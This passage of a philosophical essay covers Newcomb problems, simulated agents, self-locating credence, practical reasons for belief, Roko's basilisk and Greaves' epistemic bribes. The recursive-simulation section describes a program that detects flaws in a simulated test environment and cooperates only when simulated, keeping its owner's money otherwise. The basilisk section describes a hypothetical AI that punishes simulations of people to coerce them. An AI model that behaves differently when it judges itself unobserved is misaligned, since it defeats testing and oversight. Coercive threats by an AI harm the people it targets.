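Neal thinks such selfishness would be bizarre in someone whose thoughts are nearly identical to the real participant's and who is never sure that she isn't the real participant. He even doubts that it is coherent. He argues that who "I" am changes from minute to minute, so self-concern that ignores people who closely resemble me would also ignore my future self. A selfish person can reply that she cares about her future self because that person will continue her present life, whereas the real Ruth will not continue the life of a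 simulation that the predictor has switched off.

However, the argument for one-boxing works even if the simulated Ruth cares very little about the real Ruth. Suppose she values a dollar for the real Ruth at some fraction w of a dollar for herself. At a credence of 1/2, one-boxing is better when 1,000,000·w > 1,000, so w only has to exceed 0.001. Someone who would give up a cent to get her double ten dollars should therefore one-box. Most people probably care about a double at least that much, though Dr. Evil does not.

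### Dependence that is more complicated than copying

In the examples so far, another party either copies Ruth's choice or ignores it. Cooper and colleagues consider the more general case of anything whose behaviour the agent thinks depends on her plan, which may include randomizing. They ask when CDT, combined with suitable self-locating beliefs, will endorse the plan that is best in advance.

The main example is a pair of twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who have robbed a bank. Each can cooperate by keeping quiet or defect by testifying against the other. Dorothea's payoff is 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only Theodora defects. Theodora is awakened twice and must decide each time, and during the second awakening she doesn't remember the first. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Theodora thinks much like Dorothea but is less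 decisive.

In one version of Theodora's indecision, she behaves at each awakening as if she had run three simulations of Dorothea, followed the majority with probability 5/6 and otherwise done the opposite. With two awakenings, there are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one. Under generalised thirding, the rule that gives every expected copy equal weight, Dorothea has a credence of 6/7 that she is in one of the simulations. CDT then endorses the plan that is best in advance, which is to cooperate about 88% of the time and is worth about 2.19. As in the button problem, it also endorses inferior plans, including always defecting, which is worth about 2.08, and cooperating about 36% of the time, which is worth 1.68, the lowest of any plan.

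An exact model of this kind is possible only if some fixed number of simulated choices, plus a rule for responding to them, reproduces the other party's behaviour. This means that the probability of each response must be a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's acts that can be written with no negative coefficients. No such model fits a predictor that is certain to fill the box if Ruth tosses a fair coin, and certain to leave it empty if she is sure to one-box or sure to two-box. When she is sure to two-box, every simulation two-boxes, so the rule must be to leave the box empty whenever all the simulations two-box. But when she tosses a coin, the simulations will occasionally all two-box by chance, and the predictor will then leave the box empty, although it was supposed to be certain to fill it.

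Other kinds of dependence can be approximated with simulations. In a second version of the story, Dorothea takes a drug that makes her choose at random one time in five, and Theodora cooperates on both awakenings with exactly the probability that the drugged Dorothea cooperates. The chance that Theodora cooperates on a single awakening is then the square root of that probability, which no finite number of simulations reproduces exactly. But she could run many simulations and respond to the share that cooperate, and the match would get closer as she ran more. This works whenever the dependence is continuous, so that a small enough change in the agent's plan makes only a small change in the response. As the approximation improves, the best plans for the approximate problems approach the best plans for the original one.

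An agent using CDT checks only whether departing from its present plan would help, so it doesn't need a model that is accurate for every plan. A set of simulations that correctly captures the effect of small changes is enough. Such a set exists exactly when the dependence on the plan is differentiable, meaning it has a definite rate of change at every plan.

Generalised generalised thirding uses this rate directly and leaves out the simulations. The agent's credence that she is in a particular situation is:

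credence in situation i = ρᵢ·nᵢ / (sum of ρ·n over all situations)

Here nᵢ is the expected number of times the situation arises. The weight ρᵢ helps to measure how strongly whatever acts there responds to small changes in her plan. A second component specifies what her act would make it do, since a twin or a predictor may respond to her choice without repeating it. If everything that acts is an exact copy, all the weights can be 1 and the rule is ordinary generalised thirding. For any differentiable dependence, CDT combined with this rule endorses the best plan.

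Different weights can lead to the same decision. In the second twin story, Dorothea could use a weight of 1 throughout and give 1/3 to being herself and 2/3 to being Theodora on one of her awakenings. She could also double Theodora's weight, halve the effect of each choice made in those awakenings, and arrive at 1/5 and 4/5. She should cooperate in both cases. The same is true of explicit simulations, since one can always add some that the predictor ignores. If a perfect predictor's model of Ruth contained nine ignored simulations as well as the one it used, her credence in being simulated would rise from 1/2 to 10/11, and she should still take one box. Cooper and colleagues want beliefs that justify good plans, but beliefs that can vary this much while the evidence stays the same look more like a method of calculation than an opinion about where one is.

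The method fails when the predictions depend discontinuously on the agent's probability of one-boxing. Suppose two predictors simulate Ruth, and the box is full if at least one of them predicts one-boxing. Both predict one-boxing if she is certain to one-box, and two-boxing otherwise. Her best plan is to one-box for certain, which is worth $1,000,000. Suppose she has adopted this plan and considers departing from it once. If she is in one predictor's simulation, two-boxing does no harm, because the other predictor still fills the box. If she is the real Ruth, two-boxing gains her $1,000. So according to CDT, she should abandon the best plan unless she is certain that she is not real.

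With three simulations and a majority vote, Ruth could move gradually away from certain one-boxing until the possible gain and loss balanced. Here there is no such point, because even the smallest move empties the box. Cooper and colleagues prove that some problems with discontinuous dependence defeat every theory of self-locating belief that meets two modest conditions. First, the theory must give some credence to being each exact copy that might exist, and treat the copy's act as following one's own. Second, it must give no credence to situations that have no chance of arising.

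### Predictors that do not simulate anyone

Generalised generalised thirding can be applied to a predictor that runs no simulation, but that doesn't settle whether Ruth has any reason to think she might be that predictor's prediction. As a possible reason, Cooper and colleagues suggest that whether she identifies with something should perhaps depend only on how it behaves or functions. If so, and if the prediction is bound to match her act, she should treat it as she would an exact copy. Aaronson goes further and defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour.

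These proposals explain why Ruth might care about the prediction as if it were hers, but they give her little reason to suspect that she is inside it. Elga's principle covers situations that feel the same from the inside, and a prediction may not feel like anything. Neal describes a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor is 80% accurate, perhaps from consulting church membership lists or library records. Ruth is thinking about her choice, so she knows that she is not an entry on such a list. Her choice therefore cannot fill the box, and under CDT she should take both boxes. Neal would say the same of even a detailed simulation if it had no experiences, since Ruth knows that she has them.

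The general method does not draw this distinction. It applies to any part of the world that the agent thinks depends on her plan, whether or not that part has a mind. It could therefore be applied to the tablet from the medical example. People who take the tablet fall ill less often, so a person who knew only this could give some credence to "being" whatever settles whether she falls ill, although nobody should believe that she might be the cause of her own disease. Given that credence, under CDT she should take the tablet, even though it does nothing.

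The trouble arises because Cooper and colleagues judge a plan by what would be likely given that the agent has it, including outcomes it is evidence for but does not cause. They acknowledge that this can differ from judging the plan by its effects. If a predictor works from Ruth's genes, a commitment she makes as an adult cannot alter the prediction, so a causal theorist planning ahead at that point will still plan to two-box. For such predictors, the adjusted beliefs lead CDT to a plan that its defenders have no reason to want.

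How often this matters depends on whether a highly accurate predictor has to run a simulation. Neal argues that a simulation is necessary, because a person's choice may depend on whether an old memory surfaces or a pencil breaks while she is working out the sum. A commenter on Aaronson's post doubted this, since the predictor has to forecast only one choice and might not need to model the whole brain. Aaronson replied that a person can base that choice on anything she likes. The commenter then pointed out that if the simulation argument became famous, the predictor could check whether someone knew and accepted it. That seems right for people with settled opinions, but the check would not be almost perfectly accurate for a population that includes people who change their minds in front of the boxes.

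Neal leaves aside the case in which Ruth only suspects a simulation, but that case matters because the break-even credence is low. Let h be her initial probability that the predictor works by running one simulation of her with experiences like hers. With halfing, her credence in being simulated is h/2, so CDT recommends one-boxing if h is above about 0.2%. With thirding, her credence is h/(1 + h), and the threshold is 0.1%. Neal says that the necessary measurements and computing power are far beyond present technology, and that quantum physics rules out a perfect copy even in principle. Ruth could reasonably keep h below both thresholds if the predictor were right 80% of the time, but that would be harder to justify if it had a long record without a mistake.

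### Simulations within simulations

An artificial agent can have better grounds for this doubt than Ruth, because others can copy its program and run it. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies whether two such agents could use the doubt to cooperate. The agents face the twins' choice in its ordinary form, with one decision each and the same payoffs. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 2 when they could have cooperated and got 3.

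Showing the agents a single simulation of their encounter before they choose does not help them cooperate. An agent that has watched a simulation knows it is in the real world, where no one will react to its choice, so it defects. The simulated agents can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate either.

Kovarik and colleagues therefore let the simulated agents watch a simulation too, and so on down. Each time the device is about to start another level, there is a small chance, such as 1%, that it doesn't, which prevents an endless chain. The agents at the deepest level choose first. Those one level up see what they did and choose next, and so on up to the real agents, whose choices alone determine the payoffs. Kovarik and colleagues assume that simulated agents care only about the real world, and note that a designer might naturally build an agent with such aims. Elga's threat to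 torture a duplicate would not sway these agents.

Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection at some level below. An agent that has seen only cooperation, or no simulation at all, has a 1% chance of being real. If it is real, defecting earns 5. Otherwise the agents above it see the defection and defect too, and the real agents get 2 each. Defecting has an expected payoff of 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.03, compared with 3 for cooperating, so neither agent gains by breaking the rule. With these payoffs, the rule is stable as long as the chance of a further simulation is at least 2/3.

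The calculation is the same as for a repeated game with a 99% chance of another round each time. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real encounter to the last. Only the last round counts, but the agents don't know which round that is. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the two arrangements give the same expected payoffs for any strategies. Results about repeated games therefore carry over, including the folk theorem. Under that theorem, if further rounds are likely enough, rational players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the others could limit them to.

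Some of those outcomes are unfair. One agent could threaten to defect forever unless the other let itself be exploited whenever the number of simulations below was divisible by ten. Mutual defection also remains stable. Kovarik and colleagues expect the device to help in practice, because people would choose to hand their decisions to programs only if they expected to gain. The number of simulation levels must also stay uncertain, because if the device always ran exactly three, an agent that saw three below it would know it was real and would defect.

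This case avoids two of the disputes that complicate Newcomb's problem. First, the agents know how many levels lie below them before they choose, so no two choices in the same run look alike, and halfing and thirding agree about the chance of being real. Second, an agent cooperates because the agents above may see its choice and respond. CDT accepts this reason, which doesn't depend on treating one's own choice as a sign of what a similar agent will do.

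The arrangement depends on the agents being unable to tell that they are simulated. One might object that a computer cannot, in principle, produce real consciousness, so a conscious agent would know it was not simulated. Kovarik and colleagues reply that an artificial agent already runs on a computer and learns about its surroundings only through a stream of data, which could be identical in a simulation. Even if advanced conscious machines could tell the difference, simpler programs cannot, and people routinely test such programs undetected. The reply does not extend to Ruth, who is unsure both what her world is like and which person in it she is.

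They take more seriously the practical objection that a program might be able to tell when it is being simulated. Suppose Alice and Bob would each give generously to a charity if the other did, and they authorize a trusted third person, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 for each of them. Each gives her a program that reads the amounts chosen at the simulation levels below it and returns an amount to donate. If her computer is secure, neither program can tell whether its answer will move real money. But if the programs had to make the payments through their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would need convincing copies of the banking systems and of everything the programs could look up there. A program that found a flaw in the copies could cooperate only when simulated and otherwise keep its owner's money.

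## Rewards and penalties for holding the belief

A simulator might respond to what Ruth believes, whereas the predictor in Newcomb's problem responds to what she chooses. Suppose a simulator pays 100 to any inhabitant whose credence in being simulated is at least 0.9, whether or not that credence is accurate. Ruth's credence is 0.1, and she is sure that if she is simulated, she will be paid for reaching 0.9. She has a pill that would raise her credence to exactly 0.9.

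Taking the pill is an act like any other, and she can value it using the credence she has now. She collects the 100 only if she is simulated, so the prize is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10. Against this she has to set C, the expected cost of the choices she will later make on a credence that her evidence does not support. The pill is worth:

0.1 × 100 − C = 10 − C

She should take the pill only if C is below 10, and the pension alone could push C above that. At a credence of 0.9, she would value the pension at 10 and the trip at 60, so she would travel. At her present credence, the pension is worth 90, so she would lose 30 by travelling, and the pill is worth 10 − 30 = −20.

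Smaller mistakes take longer to outweigh the prize. Suppose Ruth can choose between 100 now and 110 later, and half of all simulated worlds would stop before the later payment arrived. She would value the later payment at 104.5 before taking the pill and at 60.5 afterwards, so the pill would lead her to take the 100, at an expected cost of 4.5. The prize would make up for two such mistakes but not three.

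Ruth could reduce C by making her important choices before she takes the pill. If she can lock her savings into the pension first, her new credence cannot affect that decision.

| Plan | If not simulated | If simulated | Value at a credence of 0.1 | Value at a credence of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the pill and save | 100 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| Take the pill and travel | 60 | 160 | 70 | 150 |
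| Lock up the savings, then take the pill | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If she used 0.9 in the calculation, she would take the pill and travel, which is the worst of the three plans by her present credence. The pill would change her credence that she is simulated, but not how likely that is on her evidence. She would probably be glad afterwards that she had taken it, but she would be just as glad if she were unsimulated and had given up her pension for a prize that nobody was going to pay. Her later approval is therefore no reason to take it now.

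The prize is also not evidence that Ruth is simulated. If it doubled, the pill would be worth 20 − C, but her credence should still be 0.1. Learning that someone has made the offer can be evidence, however. Suppose a voice from a clear sky announced the prize, and such a voice was 81 times as likely in a simulated world as in an unsimulated one. Ruth's odds of being simulated would rise from 1 to 9 to 9 to 1, a credence of 0.9. She would then qualify for the prize without the pill, and she should use 0.9 in her later decisions. A voice promising a penny would have the same effect if it was also 81 times as likely in a simulated world. In the pill example, her credence of 0.1 already takes account of how she heard about the offer.

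### Believing, pretending and trying to believe

Ruth can act like a believer without being one. She could tell her friends that the world is a simulation, or spend her savings as a believer would. A simulator who saw only her behaviour could not distinguish her from a real believer, so any reward meant for believers would also go to people who convincingly pretended to believe. If talk were enough, she would suffer some embarrassment but could earn the prize and keep her pension. If she had to spend her savings, she would lose the same 30 as a believer. Either way, the simulator would be rewarding her conduct, and her credence would again count only as a weight.

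A simulator who can read minds can reward the belief itself, so acting as if she held it would earn Ruth nothing unless acting that way also changed her mind. The simulator could inspect the computation that produces her thoughts, but would still have to work out which patterns in it amount to a credence of 0.9. Rewarding steps towards the belief is different from rewarding the belief, because the steps can fail. A simulator who sees only behaviour could reward Ruth for swallowing the pill, but would need to read her mind to know whether it had worked.

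Pascal thought that acting like a believer was a good way to become one. In his argument for the wager in *Pensées*, he imagines a man who accepts that he ought to believe in God but says he is made in such a way that he cannot. Pascal tells him to follow people who were once in the same position. They began by acting as if they believed, taking holy water and having masses said, and Pascal promises that this will "naturally make you believe, and deaden your acuteness". Ruth might do something similar by spending her evenings with people who are convinced they are simulated, talking as they do and no longer reading their critics.

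The man replies that this is what he is afraid of, and Pascal asks what he has to lose. Pascal expects him to become honest, humble, grateful and a sincere friend, and to give up only harmful pleasures. In that case C is negative, because the belief improves his life even before any reward. Ruth has no such assurance, since believing that her world will soon end would lead her to spend her pension. Deadening her acuteness might also damage her judgment about other things, which the pill would not affect. The method might also only partly work. If her new habits raised her credence to 0.6, she would get no prize but would still choose the trip, which she prefers at any credence above 0.4, and so would lose 30.

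### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes an offer that rules out pills and similar aids. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention. You keep the money even if you never drink the toxin.

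Forming the intention is harder than it sounds, because if you plan to take the money and then change your mind, you do not intend to drink. You could give yourself a reason to drink by signing away your assets to your least favourite political party if you fail to, but the contract forbids such arrangements, along with hiring a hypnotist or making yourself forget the relevant facts. The money gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink it and a good reason not to, and you know this at midnight. Kavka concludes that our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, just as our evidence limits what we can believe.

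If the simulator imposed the billionaire's rules, Ruth would likewise have a reason to want a credence of 0.9 but no reason to think she was simulated, and wanting the prize would not be enough to change her mind. In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) built a model to find the best response to the billionaire. He concluded that the resulting action was irrational, which made the model useless to a rational player. Ruth's calculation is limited in a comparable way, because it can show that she would be better off with the belief, but she may have no way of acquiring it.

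Kavka assumes the scanner never makes a mistake. Wapner also considers imperfect detectors, and reports estimates that current lie detection is right about 70% to 80% of the time. If Ruth is simulated and the simulator reads her beliefs with 80% accuracy, she has an 80% chance of the prize if she believes and a 20% chance if she does not. Believing adds 60 percentage points to her chance of being paid in that case, so it is worth 0.1 × 60 = 6 instead of 10. At 70% accuracy it is worth 4.

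Ruth can be 90% confident tonight while knowing that her pill will wear off by morning, whereas nobody can intend tonight to drink the billionaire's toxin while planning to drop that intention tomorrow. If the simulator pays for a single night's belief, C may therefore be close to zero. The pill has to wear off by itself, because Ruth would refuse an antidote. At a credence of 0.9, she would value a pension at only 10 and a trip at 60, and she would expect the antidote to make her save for the pension instead of taking the trip.

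### Whether the prize is a reason to believe

If C is 4, the pill is worth 6, and most philosophers would agree that Ruth has good reason to take it. They disagree about whether she also has a reason to be 90% confident that she is simulated, or only a reason to make herself that confident.

Derek Parfit distinguished object-given reasons, which come from facts about what one believes, from state-given reasons, which come from facts about being in the state of believing it. Evidence that Ruth is simulated would be an object-given reason for her to believe it, and the prize for believing it looks like a state-given reason. Parfit thought it better to say that such a prize gives a person reason to want the belief and to try to acquire it.

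Nishi Shah and others support this position by arguing that a reason for a belief must be something a person could base that belief on. Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, explain the argument with an offer of $1,000,000 to believe that 2 + 2 = 5. You might take a drug that would make you believe it to get the money, but you could not base the belief on the fact that you would be paid. Likewise, Ruth cannot conclude that she is probably simulated from the premise that believing it is worth 100.

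Maguire and Woods (2020) summarize a different argument, by Jonathan Way, in *The Game of Belief*. The prize gives Ruth a reason to take a pill that would make her believe she is simulated. Evidence that she is simulated would not give her a reason to take the pill, even though it would be a reason to believe that she is. Way thinks the best explanation is that prizes are reasons for acts that affect our beliefs, not for the beliefs themselves.

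Berker (2018), in *A Combinatorial Argument against Practical Reasons for Belief*, starts from cases where reasons are evenly balanced. Suppose someone offers you $1,000 to believe that the number of books in an office is odd, and another $1,000 to disbelieve it. You may go for either prize, but you should not suspend judgment, since that earns nothing. If you instead have equally strong evidence on both sides, you should suspend judgment. Reasons for action balance as the offers do, because someone with equally good reasons for two acts may choose either.

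On Berker's account, the offers are reasons for action, specifically for getting yourself to hold the belief. He also challenges anyone who disagrees to say how money and evidence combine to determine what a person should believe. Endless rules are possible, but he argues that any rule with plausible results will have been designed to produce them. On his view, Ruth has a good reason to take the pill but no practical reason to have the credence it gives her.

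One could object that the pill is only a means to the belief, so she has a reason to take it only if she has a reason to believe. Berker and Parfit can answer that a reason to *want* the belief is enough. People often have a reason to bring about a state even though they can't enter it directly for that reason. For example, someone may take a sleeping pill because she has an early train, even though she can't fall asleep just by deciding that she has a good reason to.

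### Rinard's case for equal treatment

Rinard (2017) defends the opposite view in *No Exception for Belief*. She imagines a machine with three buttons. One transports you to a rainforest in Costa Rica, one plays a favourite CD and one makes you believe in an afterlife, even though your evidence is strongly against it. All three results are linked with happiness. Rinard argues that whatever standard makes it rational to be in Costa Rica or to listen to the CD also applies to the belief. If the standard is expected value, Ruth's credence of 0.9 is rational when C is 4, because having it is worth 6 more than not having it.

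This does not make every pleasant belief rational. Rinard points out that people usually need true beliefs to get what they want, whether they are planning for retirement or judging from a crack in the basement whether the foundations are sound. In Ruth's terms, C is usually large, so on Rinard's view it is rational to follow the evidence in most cases.

Thomas Kelly and Shah hold that a person can have good reason to take such a pill even though she should not have the belief it produces. Rinard, in *Equal Treatment for Belief*, objects that nobody could satisfy both requirements, because taking the pill produces the belief. Defenders can reply that people sometimes have conflicting obligations, such as two promises they cannot both keep. Rinard thinks a person in that position should simply break one of the promises. She also thinks that advice nobody can follow is little help to someone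 deciding what to believe.

Parfit's version avoids this problem, since Ruth could try to believe and fail. Rinard objects to it with a case of two mines, each with hundreds of trapped miners. A billionaire will rescue the miners in a mine only if their captain believes that the number of stars is even, and neither captain has any evidence about it. Both captains try to believe it. Merriweather succeeds and his miners live, while Bellwether fails and his miners die. If each captain should try to believe but should not believe, then Bellwether did everything he should have done and Merriweather did not, but Rinard thinks the reverse is true.

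It would certainly be odd to criticize Merriweather. But Parfit's side can praise him for managing to form a belief that saved hundreds of people and still say that nothing he knew supported it. Rinard would agree that he had no evidence. The example shows that we can be glad someone has an unsupported belief. Both sides can accept that, so a committed opponent has little reason to count the rescue as a reason for the belief. Rinard herself says that neither side has an argument that should persuade the other.

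Rinard answers Shah more directly in *Against the New Evidentialists* (2015). She argues that opponents of practical reasons for belief set such strict conditions on what counts as a reason that those conditions would also rule out practical reasons for action, which everyone accepts. If the objection succeeds, it removes one obstacle to practical reasons for belief, but it does not by itself explain the difference Berker found between balanced offers and balanced evidence.

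Ruth's case also raises a difficulty for equal treatment. Suppose she cannot lock up her savings, so C is 30. At a credence of 0.1, she values refusing the pill at 90 and taking it at 70. At 0.9, the figures are 10 and 150. Each credence therefore looks best to someone who has it. Rinard considers the proposal that a belief is rational if it would be rational to think that no alternative would serve one's ends better. She grants that this is circular when applied to beliefs, and suggests that a defender of equal treatment should accept the circularity. But a circular standard does not help to choose between these two credences, since each supports itself.

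One could break the tie by using the credence that Ruth's evidence supports, but Rinard thinks such a standard fits poorly with the spirit of her view. Rinard can instead say that 0.1 is the only credence Ruth has when deciding about the pill, so Ruth has to use it. This gives the right answer about the pill, but it also means that the case for believing against the evidence starts from a credence that Ruth did not choose for its rewards.

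### Positions between the two

Maguire and Woods think evidence determines which belief is *correct*, while practical reasons, such as rewards, determine which belief one ought to have. They compare belief with chess. Advancing your knight may be the best move in the game even if someone threatens to punch you for it, although the threat gives you a good reason not to play it. They would call Ruth's credence of 0.9 incorrect even if she ought to have it.

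Quanbeck and Worsnip argue that practical considerations can decide only between attitudes that the evidence permits. They apply this to believing something, disbelieving it and suspending judgment, but one could extend it to credences. Suppose Ruth's evidence permits any credence from 0.05 to 0.2. A prize for reaching 0.2 could then influence which credence she adopts, but a prize for 0.9 could not. The extension suits simulations well if Weatherson is right that evidence of this kind often supports a range of probabilities rather than an exact number.

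Practical reasons might also favour a low credence in being simulated. *Pragmatic Skepticism* (Rinard 2018) describes someone who accepts that her evidence does not favour having hands over being a handless brain in a vat, but keeps her ordinary beliefs because she is better off with them. Ruth might try to justify confidence that she is unsimulated in the same way, but she would first have to work out whether it makes her better off. If a short simulation and an ordinary life were equally likely, the pension would be worth 50 and the trip 60, so confidence that led her to save would leave her 10 worse off. The defence works better for the belief that one has hands, because the possibility of being a brain in a vat does not suggest any better plan.

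### Penalties for becoming convinced

A penalty for *not* believing works like a prize for believing. If the simulator took 100 from any inhabitant whose credence was below 0.9, the pill would again be worth 10 − C. If the simulator instead penalized people with a credence of 0.9 or more, Ruth would already be safe, but she would have a reason to avoid arguments that might convince her.

Suppose she is considering reading an argument that has a 5% chance of raising her credence from 0.1 to 0.9 on good grounds, and that will otherwise lower it slightly. If it convinces her, she will choose the trip over the pension, which is then better by 50, so the chance of learning this is worth 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. But the chance that she will be convinced and really be simulated is 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5%, so with a penalty of 100, the expected penalty is 4.5. On average, she does better by 2 if she doesn't read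 it.

Using 0.9 is correct, because evidence would have brought Ruth to that credence. In ordinary decisions, people who reason well never expect to lose by looking at free evidence, since they can always ignore it. The penalty changes this because Ruth incurs it by being convinced, whatever she then does.

Hanson describes a penalty in which simulators end a world, and everyone in it, once enough of its inhabitants are convinced they are simulated. If Ruth's own conviction had a one in ten billion chance of triggering the shutdown, the added risk to her own life would be negligible. But with eight billion people in her world, the expected loss would be 0.8 lives if she is simulated, or 0.08 lives given her credence of 0.1 that she is. Someone who cares about everyone cannot dismiss the penalty just because her influence is small.

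Ruth would also need to know which way to use that influence. Hanson thinks it might also be a problem if far fewer people said they were probably simulated than did in the simulators' real history, and Ruth does not know how many did. The people in that history presumably formed their opinions by considering the arguments, so she may resemble them best by doing the same. If so, Hanson's penalty gives her no reason to raise or lower her credence.

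The penalty depends on how confident people are, while Hanson's qualification concerns what they say. If simulators count only public statements, Ruth could help keep the number down by saying nothing, whatever she privately believes.

### A threat to those who know of it

In 2010, Roko Mijic, a user of the internet forum LessWrong, described a penalty that depends on what people know. A future artificial superintelligence, otherwise benevolent, might punish only people who had known that it could exist and had not worked to create it. It would punish simulations of them, so a reader might already be one of the simulated people. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills with a look. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the forum, deleted the post and banned the subject there for five years. He worried that it would distress readers and that some version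 of the argument might work.

Ruth's prize depended on her credence, but this penalty depends on what she knows and does. Thinking the threat improbable would not spare her the penalty, but it would reduce how much the threat should influence her.

Yudkowsky argued that a benevolent AI would have no reason to carry out the threat. Once the AI exists, punishing people cannot change whether they helped. The AI might have committed itself to punishing them anyway, and the insurer example showed that a disposition to do something can be useful even if doing it brings no benefit when the time comes. But the insurer interviewed its applicants, whereas Ruth cannot examine an AI that does not yet exist. Yudkowsky similarly said that this kind of blackmail would require knowledge of the future agent that people do not have.

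Other users of the forum imagined a rival AI built to prevent the basilisk. If it punished people who had helped the basilisk, and its threat was as likely and as severe as the basilisk's, the two threats would cancel out, as opposite rewards do in the many-gods objection to Pascal's Wager.

Ruth could also adopt a policy of ignoring threats. Suppose she would lose 10 by giving in and 100 by being punished. A threatener who can predict that she would ignore a threat gains nothing by making one, so the policy may prevent her from being threatened at all. Some risk remains because some threateners predict badly or enjoy punishing people. If she has a 4% chance of being threatened anyway, and half of such threats are carried out, her expected loss is 2. If a policy of giving in would certainly attract a threat, she would lose 10 under that policy.

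The policy is harder to defend once a threat has arrived. Ruth now faces a 50% chance of losing 100 if she refuses and a certain loss of 10 if she gives in. If her choice has no other effects, CDT recommends giving in, but the ex ante policy is to refuse. With the basilisk, this conflict arises only if Ruth has some reason to think that a particular threatener will exist and carry out the threat. Reading Mijic's post gives her almost no reason to think so.

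Maguire and Woods point out that when a gunman demands that you believe something, the best response may be to open a trapdoor under him. A policy of ignoring threats also defeats the threatener, but only if the threatener wants to influence what people do. It would not protect Ruth from Hanson's simulators. If they end a world because too many of its inhabitants believe it is simulated, they are not trying to change anyone's mind and have no reason to care whether Ruth would have given in.

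## When a belief or a choice changes the odds of being simulated

In some cases, a person's beliefs or choices are linked to how likely she is to be simulated. A reward for believing that one is simulated is different, because it does not make the belief more likely to be true. The link with belief is easier to see in some simpler cases, where what a person believes affects the facts her beliefs are about.

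The philosopher Hilary Greaves described several such cases in 2013. In Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence improves his chance of making it. If his credence that he will make it is x, his chance is also x. A credence of 0.3 would therefore match his chance exactly, and so would a credence of 0.8. Bob can't work out how confident to be just from knowing how confidence affects his jump.

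In the thought experiment Imps, Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and whether they come out depends on her credence that the first child is there. If she is certain of it, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out. If her credence is 0, they will all come out. Emily could therefore be right about all ten if she became certain that the child she can see isn't there.

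Greaves was examining epistemic decision theories, which rank credences by expected accuracy much as EDT and CDT rank acts by expected utility. The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, is the average squared difference between each credence and the truth (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one). If Emily follows her evidence, she is exactly right about the first child and off by 0.5 on each of the other ten, so her squared errors total 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she takes the bribe, she is off by 1 on the first child and exactly right about the rest, so her squared errors total 1.

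Greaves found that one version of causal epistemic decision theory does well in most of her cases, but no version seems to match our intuitions in all of them. Any measure that adds up accuracy over many statements can favour one large mistake if it prevents enough small ones, but most people think Emily should still believe that the child she can see is there. Greaves took this to support the view that rational belief, as we ordinarily understand it, does not mean pursuing accuracy by whatever means work.

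### Replies to the imps' bribe

Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, defend the pursuit of accuracy by distinguishing a set of credences from the act of adopting it. They borrow an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and he buys margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping, but if the detective then writes butter, the mistake is in her notes. Credences are like the detective's notes in that they are good if they fit the world, and are no better for having changed the world to fit them.

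If Emily cares only about accuracy, taking the bribe is effective. But once she has taken it, she knows that a different set of credences, certainty that all eleven children are outside, fits the world better than hers. She could not adopt those credences without changing what the other children do, but Konek and Levinstein think this matters only to the practical question of what to do. On their account, a person is epistemically irrational if, given her evidence, she should estimate that some other credences are more accurate than her own.

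By this test, Bob may have any credence in Leap. In another of Greaves's cases, Alice's boss prefers to promote people who lack confidence, so her chance of promotion is 1 minus her credence that she will get it. She passes the test only if her credence is 1/2. Konek and Levinstein consider a boss who is certain to promote Alice if her credence is below 1/2 and certain not to otherwise. She now fails the test whatever she believes, and they accept that she cannot avoid being irrational. They compare her to someone choosing between two buttons whose payoffs depend on which one that person prefers, so that the other always pays more.

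Their account also implies that a rational Emily will knowingly end up less accurate than she could have been. They reply that there is a right way to pursue accuracy, as there is to choose a birthday present. You could guarantee that your partner gets what she wants by buying her socks and giving her a pill that makes her want them, but this is not how to find a good present.

In *Accuracy and the Imps*, Joyce and Weatherson (2019) argue that the bribe does not even make Emily more accurate. Her credences about each of the eleven children commit her to credences in claims about more than one child, such as the claim that the first child is outside if and only if a particular summerhouse child is. Before the bribe, her credence in this claim is 0.5, which is its chance of being true. Afterwards, her credence is 0, although the claim is true.

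There are 2,048 possible combinations of children inside and outside. If Emily follows her evidence, she spreads her credence evenly over the 1,024 in which the first child is outside, and her squared errors over all the combinations add up to just under 1. If she takes the bribe, she is certain of a false combination and gives no credence to the true one, so her squared errors add up to 2, the highest total possible for coherent credences.

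This reply covers bribes that require certainty in something false. Joyce and Weatherson admit that it does not cover smaller ones, such as raising one credence from 0.9, the correct chance, to 0.91 in return for certainty about a fair coin toss. Raising the credence adds only 0.0001 to the expected squared error, while certainty about the toss removes 0.25. They do not settle whether to accept such a bribe, but think the intuition against it is weaker. A simulator could offer Ruth the same kind of exchange, asking her to move from 0.10 to 0.11 and then making one of her other forecasts come true.

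In *Belief downloaders and epistemic bribes*, Schwarz rejects the assumption behind most of this discussion that the problem arises because Emily's belief changes what the other children do. He compares her with a person in David Christensen's example who owns a device that replaces one of his beliefs about fish with an expert's. Using the device seems acceptable, even if he loses a few true beliefs as a result. Emily's bribe seems wrong because she would have experiences of a child while feeling sure that no child was there and that she wasn't hallucinating.

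The imps could avoid this mismatch by also making Emily believe she had taken a drug that causes hallucinations of children. Schwarz still thinks this would be irrational, though he is less sure. He suggests that beliefs about whether our senses are reliable matter far more than beliefs about fish, so a few extra truths about children cannot make up for Emily being wrong about her senses. This second explanation applies more directly to Ruth, because her experiences might be the same whether or not she is simulated, and so neither belief need conflict with them. But if she were falsely convinced that her world began this morning, her judgment about almost everything else would suffer.

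### Credences that make themselves correct

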